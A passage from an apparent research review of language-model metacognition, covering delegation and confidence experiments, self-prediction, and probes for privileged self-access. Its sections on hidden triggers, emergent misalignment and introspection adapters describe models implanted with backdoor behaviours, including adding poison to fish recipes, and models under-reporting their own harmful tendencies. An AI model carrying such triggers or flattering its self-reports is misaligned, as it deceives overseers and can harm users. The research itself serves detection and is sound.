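Ackerman also compared delegation with stated confidence in the same untrained models. The models rated their chance of answering a question correctly by choosing one of eight ranges, from under 5% to over 90%. In most cases, these reports followed surface cues more closely, and the entropy of the answers less closely, than the delegation decisions did. In a simpler game, where models could pass on a question instead of delegating it, their decisions depended more on apparent difficulty than in the Delegate Game. These results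 suggest that the models have information about their uncertainty that their reports don't fully use. If so, practice in delegation might improve the reports.

### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other test measures whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the ordinary test, with a message that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. It does not see the earlier answer, so it has to work out what it would have said. To allow for answers that change by chance, Ackerman subtracted the rate of change under a neutral message saying that the response had been lost. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models whose results on both the science and the factual questions could not be explained by another strategy, such as adding random variation.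 Success on this test did not correlate with success at delegating, so anticipating an answer may be a different skill from judging whether it will be right.

### Training a model to delegate

Ackerman's experiments show what models do without special training. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* tests whether practice in delegation improves stated confidence. It used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and two tasks:

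- In the Delegate Game, the model decides whether to answer a question or defer.
- In the Explicit Confidence Task, it states its confidence. The experimenters then compare this with its uncertainty among the answer options when it answers the question directly, in a separate pass.

The experimenters fine-tuned the model on the Delegate Game with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training labels had only two values, answer or delegate. After this training, the model's stated confidence in the Explicit Confidence Task matched its uncertainty more closely.

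This is zero-shot format transfer, which is more informative than success on a reworded question. The labels contained no confidence levels, so the model could not have learned from them how to state one. To rate its confidence on a scale, it would have had to use something it had learned about when to delegate.

These claims come from an abstract on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers cannot compare the improvement with what a different prompt could achieve. It also contains no result for the reverse direction, from stating confidence to delegating. The abstract is probably for a workshop paper, because its web address lacks an element that the addresses of main-conference papers have in Hugging Face's *icml 2026*, a list of the papers presented that year.

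The model had some of the skill before it learned to delegate. Even before instruction training, the pre-trained version's stated confidence matched its uncertainty better than chance, and instruction training improved the match. The interpretation in the abstract is that the ability is latent, meaning that the model already has an internal signal of its uncertainty and training connects that signal to reports and decisions.

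Prompting alone may not make this connection. Zhang and colleagues instructed three open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, to make their stated confidence reflect their internal probabilities. The added instruction did not significantly change the average stated confidence or its correlation with those probabilities. Training on delegation would do more than this instruction did if it strengthened that correlation.

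### Matching uncertainty is not the same as being right

The benchmark in the Explicit Confidence Task is the model's uncertainty, not whether its answers are correct. The two can be very different, as in the following invented example:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | 0.02, 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Entropy | 0.42 bits | 1.92 bits |
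| Model's answer | B | A |
| Correct answer | C | A |
| Confidence that matches the uncertainty | High | Low |
| Confidence that matches correctness | Low | High |

Suppose a model is confident but wrong on question 1, and uncertain but right on question 2. If it reports high confidence on the first and low confidence on the second, it has described its uncertainty perfectly, but the AUROC of its confidence over the two questions is 0 because the wrong answer received the higher confidence. Real models score higher because their uncertain answers are wrong more often than their certain ones. The size of the improvement depends on the model and the questions. In Ackerman's multiple-choice tests, the AUROC of the models' own answer probabilities ranged from about 0.5 to 0.75.

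These probabilities limit how useful the trained confidence can be. If a model's stated confidence perfectly matched its uncertainty, and that uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.6, the stated confidence would too. The model would have learned to report roughly how consistent its outputs are, not whether its answers are right.

Uncertainty is still a reasonable benchmark for studying the internal signal, because it does not penalise a model for confident mistakes that its internal state did not reflect. But uncertainty measured in a separate pass is only a proxy for whatever signal the model uses. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B is more than a readout of the probabilities of the words in an answer, and reflects a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. A model that improved this evaluation could become better at spotting its errors while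 its stated confidence matched the Explicit Confidence Task's benchmark less closely.

What the model learned also depends on how the experimenters chose the training labels. If they labelled questions "delegate" when the model was uncertain, they trained it to recognise the same quantity that the confidence task measures. If they used wrong answers instead, they trained it on correctness, and the improved match with uncertainty would be a side effect. The abstract doesn't include this detail. The training and the test use different formats in either case.

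### Changing the signal inside the model

Better performance in both tasks does not prove that a model uses the same signal for both, so researchers have also intervened in models' internal activity. They look for a direction, a pattern of activity that strengthens or weakens as the model's uncertainty changes. One simple method is to subtract the average activity on questions where the model is certain from the average on questions where it is uncertain. They then add the pattern to the model's activity, or remove it, and observe whether the model's behaviour changes.

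*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why the prompts used to find the direction need to be chosen carefully. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and two other small models with prompts that asked for only an answer, only the model's confidence, or both. Separate prompts help distinguish activity related to being correct from activity related to expressing confidence. Adding a direction to the activity at every word of the answer gave more stable results than adding it only at the end of the prompt.

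The fine-tuning experiment with Llama-3.1-8B produced three findings of this kind. After training, the model's activity while it stated its confidence contained more information about its uncertainty in the direct-answer pass. The directions for stated confidence were similar to those for answer certainty. Intervening on the relevant directions changed the stated confidence but left the accuracy of the answers largely intact, whereas an intervention that simply disrupted the model would probably have damaged its answers too.

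*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* examined delegation in a larger model. It found directions in the model's activations that tracked the uncertainty of its answers to multiple-choice questions. The same directions also tracked the model's stated confidence and its delegation, and they carried over to other datasets. Adding them to the activations changed how often the model delegated.

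Removing the directions had a weaker and less consistent effect, so the directions can influence delegation, but the model doesn't depend on them alone. It may hold the same information in several places, or it may also use cues unrelated to its uncertainty. The study also found that the directions became associated with abstaining in the model's output. Adding one might therefore make the model more likely to write the word for "delegate" without making it less confident in its answer. An experimenter could check this by swapping the words for answering and delegating, or by testing whether the same intervention lowers the model's stated confidence.

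### What the transfer implies about a shared signal

The transfer from delegation to stated confidence is evidence that a model does not learn a completely separate routine for each format. The interventions add some support, since activity related to uncertainty appears to affect both reports and decisions.

The shared signal may not be self-knowledge. Practice in delegation could teach the model which questions look difficult, and its confidence reports would then track its uncertainty too, because models tend to be more uncertain on difficult questions. The abstract mentions no control like Ackerman's for surface difficulty. Fine-tuning might also have made the model better at handling multiple-choice prompts. Training a second copy on the same questions, with the answer and delegate labels shuffled, would reveal any improvement that did not depend on the labels.

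The result also does not contradict the failure of transfer between rating and choosing, because the two studies used different models and benchmarks, and because delegating, like stating confidence, requires judging only one question.

A stronger experiment would train a model only to delegate, find the direction in its activations that delegation depends on, and block that direction while the model states its confidence. If the model lost its improvement in stated confidence but kept its accuracy and the skill it had before training, the two tasks would share the signal that training improved. If the improvement remained, it would have to come from something else, such as a better estimate of how hard the question looks.

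## From trained habits to descriptions of those habits

The experiments so far tested whether models know what they know. Self-knowledge also covers how a model tends to act, such as whether it takes risks or writes insecure code. To test this, researchers train a model on examples that show a behaviour but never describe it, and then ask the model about itself. The format always changes between training and testing, because the model is trained to act and then asked for a description.

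### Risky choices, insecure code and a word game

Betley, Bao and colleagues introduced the test in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). In one experiment, they trained models to prefer risky options to safe ones, without labelling the options as risky or safe. They then asked how the model would describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives "Risk-seeking" as a typical answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that models trained on insecure code could also state that the code they wrote was insecure.

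Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the experiments with open models:

- Risky choices: Gemma 2 9B learned to prefer, for example, a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one.
- Insecure code: Qwen2.5 Coder 32B learned to write programs with security flaws.
- Make Me Say: Gemma 2 27B learned a game in which it leads another player to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying the word or revealing its aim.

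In the questions about risk, the model had to choose between the words "risk" and "safety", name the way it had learned to choose between lotteries, and rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. In the questions about code, it had to answer with one word or a number. For the word game, it had to pick the secret word from a list of ten, give its dictionary definition, or name a film with the word in its title.

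The table shows the share of replies that described the trained habit. The small adapter is a rank-1 LoRA adapter in a single layer, and the full adapter covers every layer. A steering vector is a fixed pattern that the experimenters add to the original model's activations.

| Trained habit | Small adapter | Full adapter | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
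| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

These scores pool all the question types, so they don't show whether a model is good with words but poor with numbers, or the reverse. The tables also lack scores for the untrained models. The closest thing to a baseline is the scores of 0.10 to 0.22 that came from adding the steering vector for risky choices and then asking about code, or the other way round.

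The perfect score on risk is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because a model that has learned to always pick the risky option might choose "risk" over "safety" out of the same habit. The rating from 0 to 100 is a better test, since it doesn't offer two options. The word game is better still, because its training rewarded the model for avoiding the secret word, so picking "ring" from a list goes against that habit.

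### Would a shift in one concept be enough?

Training on risky choices might strengthen everything the model associates with risk. The model would then be more likely both to choose risky options and to write "risky" in a sentence about itself. The description would be correct even though the model had not monitored its own behaviour.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) provides good evidence for this explanation in Gemma 3 12B. The researchers trained an adapter in one layer on either risky or safe choices and recorded what it added to the model's activity. The adapter added nearly the same pattern whether the model was reading a training example or an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. A single steering vector trained from scratch produced the right self-descriptions at least as well as the adapter. The ten words most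 favoured by the pattern from training on safe choices included "cautious", "lowering" and the Chinese word for "reduce".

The results of Bozoukov and colleagues support the same conclusion. The steering vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and removing the code vectors from the risk vectors left the risk scores at 0.92 or higher. If training had improved a model's general ability to describe itself, the two sets of vectors should have had something in common.

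Lindsey draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the steering result. He argues that a model steered towards risk may recognise its own risk-seeking through an introspective mechanism similar to the one in his own experiments. In those, he added the pattern for a concept to a model's activity and asked whether the model noticed an injected "thought", which it sometimes did.

Both sides accept that the same internal change produces the behaviour and the description, so the steering result alone can't settle their disagreement. Asking the steered model about other people would help. If it also calls a typical accountant a risk-taker, the training has shifted its concept of a risk-taker. If it applies the label only to itself, the training has changed something more specific.

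In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples becomes harmful more generally. The resulting models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original model did, and than they did after further training reversed the misalignment. Their ratings therefore followed their current behaviour, but this does not separate the two explanations, because the ratings would shift in the same way if they reflected a concept of harmfulness that training first strengthened and then weakened.

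### Behaviour behind a hidden trigger

Models find it harder to describe a habit that appears only under a rare condition. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to choose riskily when a trigger was present and safely otherwise. It did this almost perfectly on new examples, but on questions testing whether it could report the trigger-dependent behaviour, it scored lower than before training. A model can therefore learn a conditional habit without being able to report it. Betley and colleagues had obtained better results with this task, so the failure may depend on the model or the training.

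The concept explanation would predict this kind of failure. Training that makes a model favour risk in every context will also affect how it describes itself. But if the training only takes effect when a trigger is present, it won't affect the model's answer to a question about itself that doesn't contain the trigger.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, implanted seven behaviours in copies of Qwen3 14B, most of which appeared only in response to a trigger. One copy replied in French whenever the prompt contained a particular code word. Another learned to add poisonous ingredients to fish recipes, and also began giving dangerous advice on other subjects when a prompt mentioned the sea. General questions, such as whether the copy's replies were unusual in any way, usually failed to reveal the behaviour. Three of the copies developed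 broader misbehaviour than their training examples contained, and none of these three gave a correct report in 500 replies.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls untrained self-description unreliable and tries to fix it with a second round of training. An adapter learns to report the behaviour of many models with known habits, and can then be attached to a new model. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that the adapter's success was hard to predict. On all 100 prompts, it detected a habit of inserting French phrases, but it never detected the habit of replying wholly in French. When it missed a habit, it usually made up another behaviour.

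Kutsyk and Zieliński instead trained a separate adapter for each model. Their method works as follows:

1. Find a direction for the acquired behaviour by comparing the model's average activity on its fine-tuning data and on neutral prompts.
2. Train the adapter on general questions about the model, whose answers begin with words such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is".
3. During that training, push the model's activity towards the behaviour's direction while it completes the answer.
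4. Limit the push, so that the model describes the behaviour instead of performing it.

They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of five replies described the right behaviour. Their adapters averaged a success rate of 0.66 across the seven behaviours and one control without a hidden behaviour, compared with 0.39 for the general adapter. False behaviours still appeared in 29% of all replies, down from 59%.

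To test whether the adapter was just describing the fine-tuning data, the researchers repeated the experiment at five points during the training of the model that switched to French. At most 8% of prompts produced a correct report when the model had barely learned the habit, compared with more than half once it had learned most of it. This suggests that the adapter draws on what the model has learned, although the evidence comes from one habit. The result doesn't show that the model could have described the habit unaided, since the researchers had to locate the relevant activity and train the model to use it in its answers.

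### Reporting numbers that common sense cannot supply

A concept such as risk is broad enough to affect many answers at once. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used much more specific habits, which make the concept explanation less plausible:

1. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each making one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators.
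2. Each option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, they drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. The character preferred the option with the higher score, Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i and xᵢ its value.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character. The weights themselves never appeared.
4. They estimated the weights that each trained model was actually using from its choices between new options.
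5. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. When the untrained versions answered the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Because the weights were random, a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not have guessed the weights from what most buyers want.

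This is a stronger case of zero-shot format transfer than the experiments on risk. Training required a choice between two options, while the test required five numbers, and no single shift towards one concept could produce the right numbers for 100 characters. However, a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variance unexplained.

Even so, the models may not have inspected how they decide. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could have created a disposition to report the weights as well as to use them. The prompts also told the model to imagine being a particular character, so it might have learned facts about Macbeth's taste in condos and reported them as it would any other facts about a character.

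A second round of training, on accurate reports for half the characters, raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. For new characters whose preferences the models had to supply themselves, it raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.40 to 0.70. The models had now practised the reporting format, so these gains are not zero-shot format transfer. For the new characters, the models could also have used common sense to make both the choices and the reports.

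### Predicting one's own answers

In an earlier paper, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own single answers instead of their general habits. In an invented example, a model might reply "Peru" when asked to name a South American country. The matching prediction question is "If someone asked you to name a South American country, what would be the second letter of your answer?" The model should reply "e" without first writing "Peru".

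Binder and colleagues also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. In one comparison, the first model correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while the second correctly predicted the first model's behaviour 31.8% of the time. If the training examples contained everything needed for the predictions, the second model should have done as well. Binder and colleagues took the difference as evidence of privileged access, meaning that the first model had information about itself that the second could not get from the examples.

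The researchers then fine-tuned the first model on different answers to change its behaviour, without giving it any new practice at prediction. Its predictions were far from accurate, but they shifted towards the new behaviour, matching it 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had memorised facts about its old behaviour would have kept predicting that behaviour.

The advantage over a second model is still open to doubt because it depends on how well the second model learned its task. Training the second model on more examples, or using one more like the first, might narrow the gap. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song et al., 2025) proposes a stricter criterion, which requires a model's report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

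Binder and colleagues recognise that a model could also succeed by self-simulation, working out internally that it would answer "Peru" and then identifying the second letter. This would give it genuine information about itself, but would not require a separate mechanism for monitoring its thoughts.

Self-simulation would explain why prediction failed on long outputs such as stories, since a model can't work out a whole story before it writes the first word of its prediction. The training also didn't improve results on related tasks, including tests of self-awareness and coordination with copies of the same model. So where the training did improve self-prediction, it did so mainly on tasks similar to those the model had practised. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that frontier models have privileged access to how they will respond, but that their performance does not readily transfer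 across tasks.

### The 2026 reality check

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense has two conditions. The task must require privileged access, so that the answer can't be worked out from the prompt alone. The model must also use a second-order representation, meaning a representation of one of its own internal states. Self-simulation meets the first condition but not the second. Singh and colleagues tested three studies that had reported positive results without special training, but they did not repeat the experiments on self-prediction or trained habits.

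In the first, a model saw sentences with labels calculated from its own internal activity, and had to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's initial encodings of the words, before any layer had processed them. It predicted one version of the labels as well as the model did. For another version, they scrambled the labels used to define the pattern of activity, so that the pattern no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would reach by always guessing the most common label.

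The second study asked models to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly their activity favoured a known fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt. A classifier given only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", reached accuracies of 0.50 to 0.57, while the models reached 0.42 to 0.54. Both results show that the models could have matched their scores without using their internal states, but they don't prove that the models ignored those states.

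The third was Lindsey's experiment on injected thoughts. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt said the model was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its activity. If a model can detect an injection, it should not report one in these trials. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's original pattern, with few false alarms on normal trials, yet they often reported an injection in the new trials. They still failed to tell the cases apart when "manipulated prompt" was one of the possible answers. Llama mostly chose "injection", and Qwen favoured "no intervention".

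These models may therefore detect that something is odd without knowing what. Singh and colleagues expect that training could teach the models to distinguish the two cases, but they left it out because it might install a mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general ability.

### Is the description about this model?

A model's description of itself can be correct just because most models behave that way. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this with nine evaluations and 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each exam subject when the user pushes back. The model then predicted its rate for each subject, and the score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates.

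| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's report on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Same question, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Model's choice between two situations | 0.22 |
| Model's report on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Same information, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports on themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
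| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The format mattered even without training. When asked directly for the rate of some bad behaviour, models often answered 0% for every situation, so their answers didn't show which situations were worse. Asking them to choose between two situations avoids this bias, and it raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.22. But the information this format revealed was probably not specific to the model, because asking about AI agents in general also worked better than direct self-report.

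The averages over other models have an unfair advantage, since averaging removes individual errors. In a fairer comparison, models' answers correlated almost as strongly with the behaviour of other individual models (0.25) as with their own (0.27). Putting "you" in the question mainly made the answers more flattering. On the evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

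These results are consistent with the experiments on trained habits. A model trained to take every risk has one unusual tendency, and a single fact is enough to describe it. Blandfort and Pawar asked about small differences in behaviour across many situations, which nobody had trained into the models. On some evaluations, most of those differences were common to all the models, so there was little self-knowledge to find. On others, mainly those where models acted as agents, up to about 97% of the measurable variation was specific to the model, but the self-reports still predicted it poorly.

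Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved self-prediction, but only in the form used in training. Training on rates for whole categories of situation improved reports of such rates, but not predictions from the exact test questions. Training on single prompts improved predictions for single prompts, but not descriptions of general tendencies. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their reports partly described how they had acted before it.

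That last result seems to conflict with *Looking Inward*, where predictions changed along with the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation consistent with both results. A model can compute its answer to a prompt while reading it, so training can connect that answer to a prediction, and the prediction will change when the answer does. But while reading one conversation, the model does not compute how often it caves in across hundreds of them. Training can only teach it that rate as a fact, which goes out of date when the behaviour changes.

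## What trained confidence tracks outside its training data

A model trained to predict whether it will answer correctly could learn to detect how settled it is on an answer to the current question, or it could learn facts about its own record, such as that it usually fails at law questions. A transfer score shows that something carried over, but not which of the two. Researchers have tried to distinguish them by changing the subject of the questions or by having a different model make the prediction. They mostly kept the prompt format the same, so applying their findings to format changes is an inference.

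### Accuracy and output consistency

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered university-level exam subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the training left out whole topics. In medicine, for example, the models trained on topics such as surgery and pharmacology and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

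For each question, Yax and colleagues calculated two quantities from the probabilities that the model gave to the options:

- Accuracy is the probability of the correct option.
- Output consistency is how strongly the probabilities concentrate on one option, right or wrong.

The formula for output consistency is

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if a single option has all the probability. The following invented cases have four options:

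| Probabilities | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option 0.95, the rest shared equally | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| One wrong option 0.95, the rest shared equally | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Correct option 0.5, one wrong option 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four options 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The first two rows differ only in accuracy, because entropy ignores which option is correct.

Yax and colleagues added a LoRA adapter to each model, along with a linear probe that computes one number from the model's internal activations. They trained the adapter and probe together to predict the original model's accuracy on each question. The adapted copy could no longer answer questions, only predict the original's accuracy.

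On the held-out topics, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it, with increases for every model on every set of questions. But the first figure comes from percentages the models wrote and the second from the probe, so part of the rise may come from reading the activations instead of the text. Yax and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and point out that an untrained probe produces arbitrary numbers. A probe trained on the unchanged model would be a fairer baseline, because the difference between its correlation and the correlation after full training would show how much the adapter contributed.

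### Confident mistakes

Qwen3.5-9B was trained to predict its accuracy, but on the held-out medical topics its confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high on questions the model usually answered correctly, lower on questions where its answers varied, and high again on many questions where accuracy was near zero because it consistently chose a wrong option. Its predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

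This is how a good predictor would behave if it knew how the model's probabilities were spread but not which option was correct. Suppose that an option with probability p turns out to be correct a share p of the time. The expected accuracy on a question is then

Σ pᵢ × pᵢ = Σ pᵢ²

because the model gives option i a probability of pᵢ, and that option has the same probability of being the correct one. With four equal options the sum is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and it can't go any lower. For each of the first two rows in the table, it is about 0.90. The best prediction is therefore the same whether the model has settled on the right option or a wrong one. Yax and colleagues make a similar point informally. A model has access to its beliefs but not to the truth, and a firmly held false belief may produce the same internal signal as a true one.

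Most of the models showed this pattern on the exam and medical questions, where the correlation of confidence with accuracy averaged 0.12 lower than its correlation with consistency. The pattern reversed in arithmetic, where the correlation with accuracy was higher by an average of 0.27 across the ten models. For Qwen3.5-9B, for example, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Trained confidence could apparently be used to detect many confident mistakes in arithmetic.

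### Distance from the training data

The arithmetic test was closer to its training data than the other tests were to theirs. The held-out topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training included harder multiplication as well as addition and subtraction at every level. In the exam set, the models trained on subjects such as physics and law and were tested on philosophy, history and computer science.

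Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on every question set to find out whether closeness explained the reversal. Models trained on arithmetic tracked consistency on exam and medical questions. Models trained on exam or medical questions tracked consistency on every set, including arithmetic. So arithmetic mistakes are not inherently easy to detect, and a model needs practice on similar problems to notice them.

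Yax and colleagues also measured how far each of the 38,581 test questions was from its 100 nearest training questions, using a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. Trained confidence was closer to accuracy for nearby questions and closer to consistency for distant ones. Distance correlated with this difference at 0.49, accounting for about a quarter of the variation. The correlation was calculated across arithmetic and the other subjects together, so some of it may reflect other differences between arithmetic and those subjects.

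Early in training on exam or medical questions, the models' confidence tracked consistency on both the training questions and the held-out topics. With further training, it came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still tracked consistency on the held-out topics. This later learning looks like memory of how the model had done on particular questions. In arithmetic, confidence began to track accuracy almost immediately, including on the held-out problems.

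Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking first-person metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state. They call accuracy tracking third-person metacognition, because an outside observer could learn the same thing from the model's record. Accuracy tracking might also come from improved arithmetic, since the training targets reveal which options are correct. For example, if the model gives option B a probability of 0.95 and the target is 0.02, the target indicates that B is wrong. After 108,000 arithmetic problems, the adapted copy may have become better at arithmetic than the original and may spot mistakes by finding the right answer. Training another probe to pick out the correct option would show whether this had happened.

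The probe read activations at the end of the network, which determine the answer probabilities, so its position could have favoured consistency. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence still tracked consistency on the exam and medical questions. In arithmetic, accuracy's lead over consistency shrank from 0.27 to 0.02. Tracking consistency therefore does not depend on the final layers, but tracking accuracy seems to need something from the second half of the network.

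These findings come from small models that were compressed to save memory and answered without written reasoning, but they affect how to interpret the transfer experiments. A model could do well in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, or in the test of transfer from delegation to stated confidence, by tracking consistency alone.

### Predicting another model's answers

Even if trained confidence tracks how consistently a model answers, it may not rely on information that only that model has. Other models may answer the same questions inconsistently too, and Yax and colleagues did not test whether one model could learn to predict another's consistency.

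*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict which exam questions each of the two would answer correctly. They gave one version of the predictor only the question, and the other both the question and the response. The table gives the AUROC of the predictions.

| Predictor and target | Question only | Question and response |
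|---|---|---|
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 0.720 | 0.791 |
| Llama predicts Llama | 0.728 | 0.775 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 0.737 | 0.790 |
| Qwen predicts Llama | 0.703 | 0.804 |
| Average for self-prediction | 0.724 | 0.783 |
| Average for cross-prediction | 0.720 | 0.797 |

The two averages are the fairest comparison. Each includes both models once as predictor and once as target, so neither a generally better predictor nor an easier target can explain a gap between them. With only the question visible, models predicted themselves 0.004 better than they predicted each other, a negligible difference. A second pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, gave a difference of 0.005. Without training, the gap for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama was larger, at 0.03, but the predictions were poor.

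When Llama's responses were visible, Qwen predicted their correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, since Qwen answered 72% of the exam questions correctly and Llama answered 66%. Judging a visible response is closer to marking an exam than to self-assessment, so knowing more about the subject helps.

Training on several models' responses also worked better than training on one model's responses alone. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the responses of eight models, including itself. It then judged its own responses with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's responses. On Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training, it scored 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini. The general predictor had about eight times as many training examples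 as the single-model predictors, although the examples covered the same exam questions.

These results count against the idea that a model has privileged access to its own correctness, as does the earlier finding that Mistral 7B was better at spotting LLaMA-2's errors than LLaMA-2 was. But equal scores do not prove that private information is absent. Suppose Llama has an internal signal of whether it has retrieved a fact. Because Qwen can usually recall the same facts, that signal will also predict Qwen's success, and Llama will appear to predict both models' success equally well.

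Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this possibility with Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On average, two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Ashuach and colleagues recorded each model's activations as it read a question, and trained probes on them to predict whether that model, or one of the others, would answer correctly. Over all the questions, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage over another model's in predicting whether it would be right.

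They then scored the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave the best predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On maths questions, its own activations still had no advantage. This difference makes sense if the private information concerns memory, since models memorise somewhat different facts, but the same calculations tend to be difficult for all of them. The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew with depth, which fits that explanation.

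However, the advantage was only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC for the three original models when Ashuach and colleagues added a 32-billion-parameter model as a rival source of activations. The published figures imply that probes on a model's own activations scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, which is close to chance.

The choice of questions also puts the rival probe at a disadvantage. It learned that whatever makes its own model succeed usually makes the target succeed, but Ashuach and colleagues picked exactly the questions where this is false. The size of the gap therefore exaggerates the target's self-knowledge. Still, a consistent gap would be surprising if the models held no information specific to themselves. The probes read the activations directly, so the gap doesn't show whether the models can report this information.

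Evidence on whether models know their own behaviour, as opposed to whether their answers are correct, is also mixed. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions about themselves were almost as accurate for other models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its own answer helped to predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a model in another family that gave the same answer.

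### A shared sense of difficulty

A model could get a fairly good AUROC just by judging how hard a question is for language models in general. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting examined whether models do this, using yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 models made by seven developers. In the simplest version of the hypothesis, all the models share one difficulty scale, and each model says yes to the questions below its own cut-off. When two models disagree about a question, the one with the higher cut-off should then always be the one that says yes.

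To test this, Moran and Whiting estimated how closely the models' underlying confidence would correlate after adjusting for their different cut-offs. The evidence for a shared scale was clearest on factual questions from a reading test with the passages removed, where a single factor accounted for about 55% of the variance in confidence. Exam and legal questions had a more complicated structure, and the statistical assumptions failed on some of the maths and coding problems.

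A more direct test uses questions that one model predicts it can answer and another predicts it can't. If the predictions contain information specific to each model, the first model should do better on these questions. Moran and Whiting measured this with a rank correlation, which averaged only 0.037 on the factual questions and disappeared when they compared only models with similar overall accuracy.

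Maths seemed to be an exception, because a positive correlation remained even between equally accurate models. The correlation came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it before answering, so their confidence was a judgement of a finished attempt rather than a prediction.

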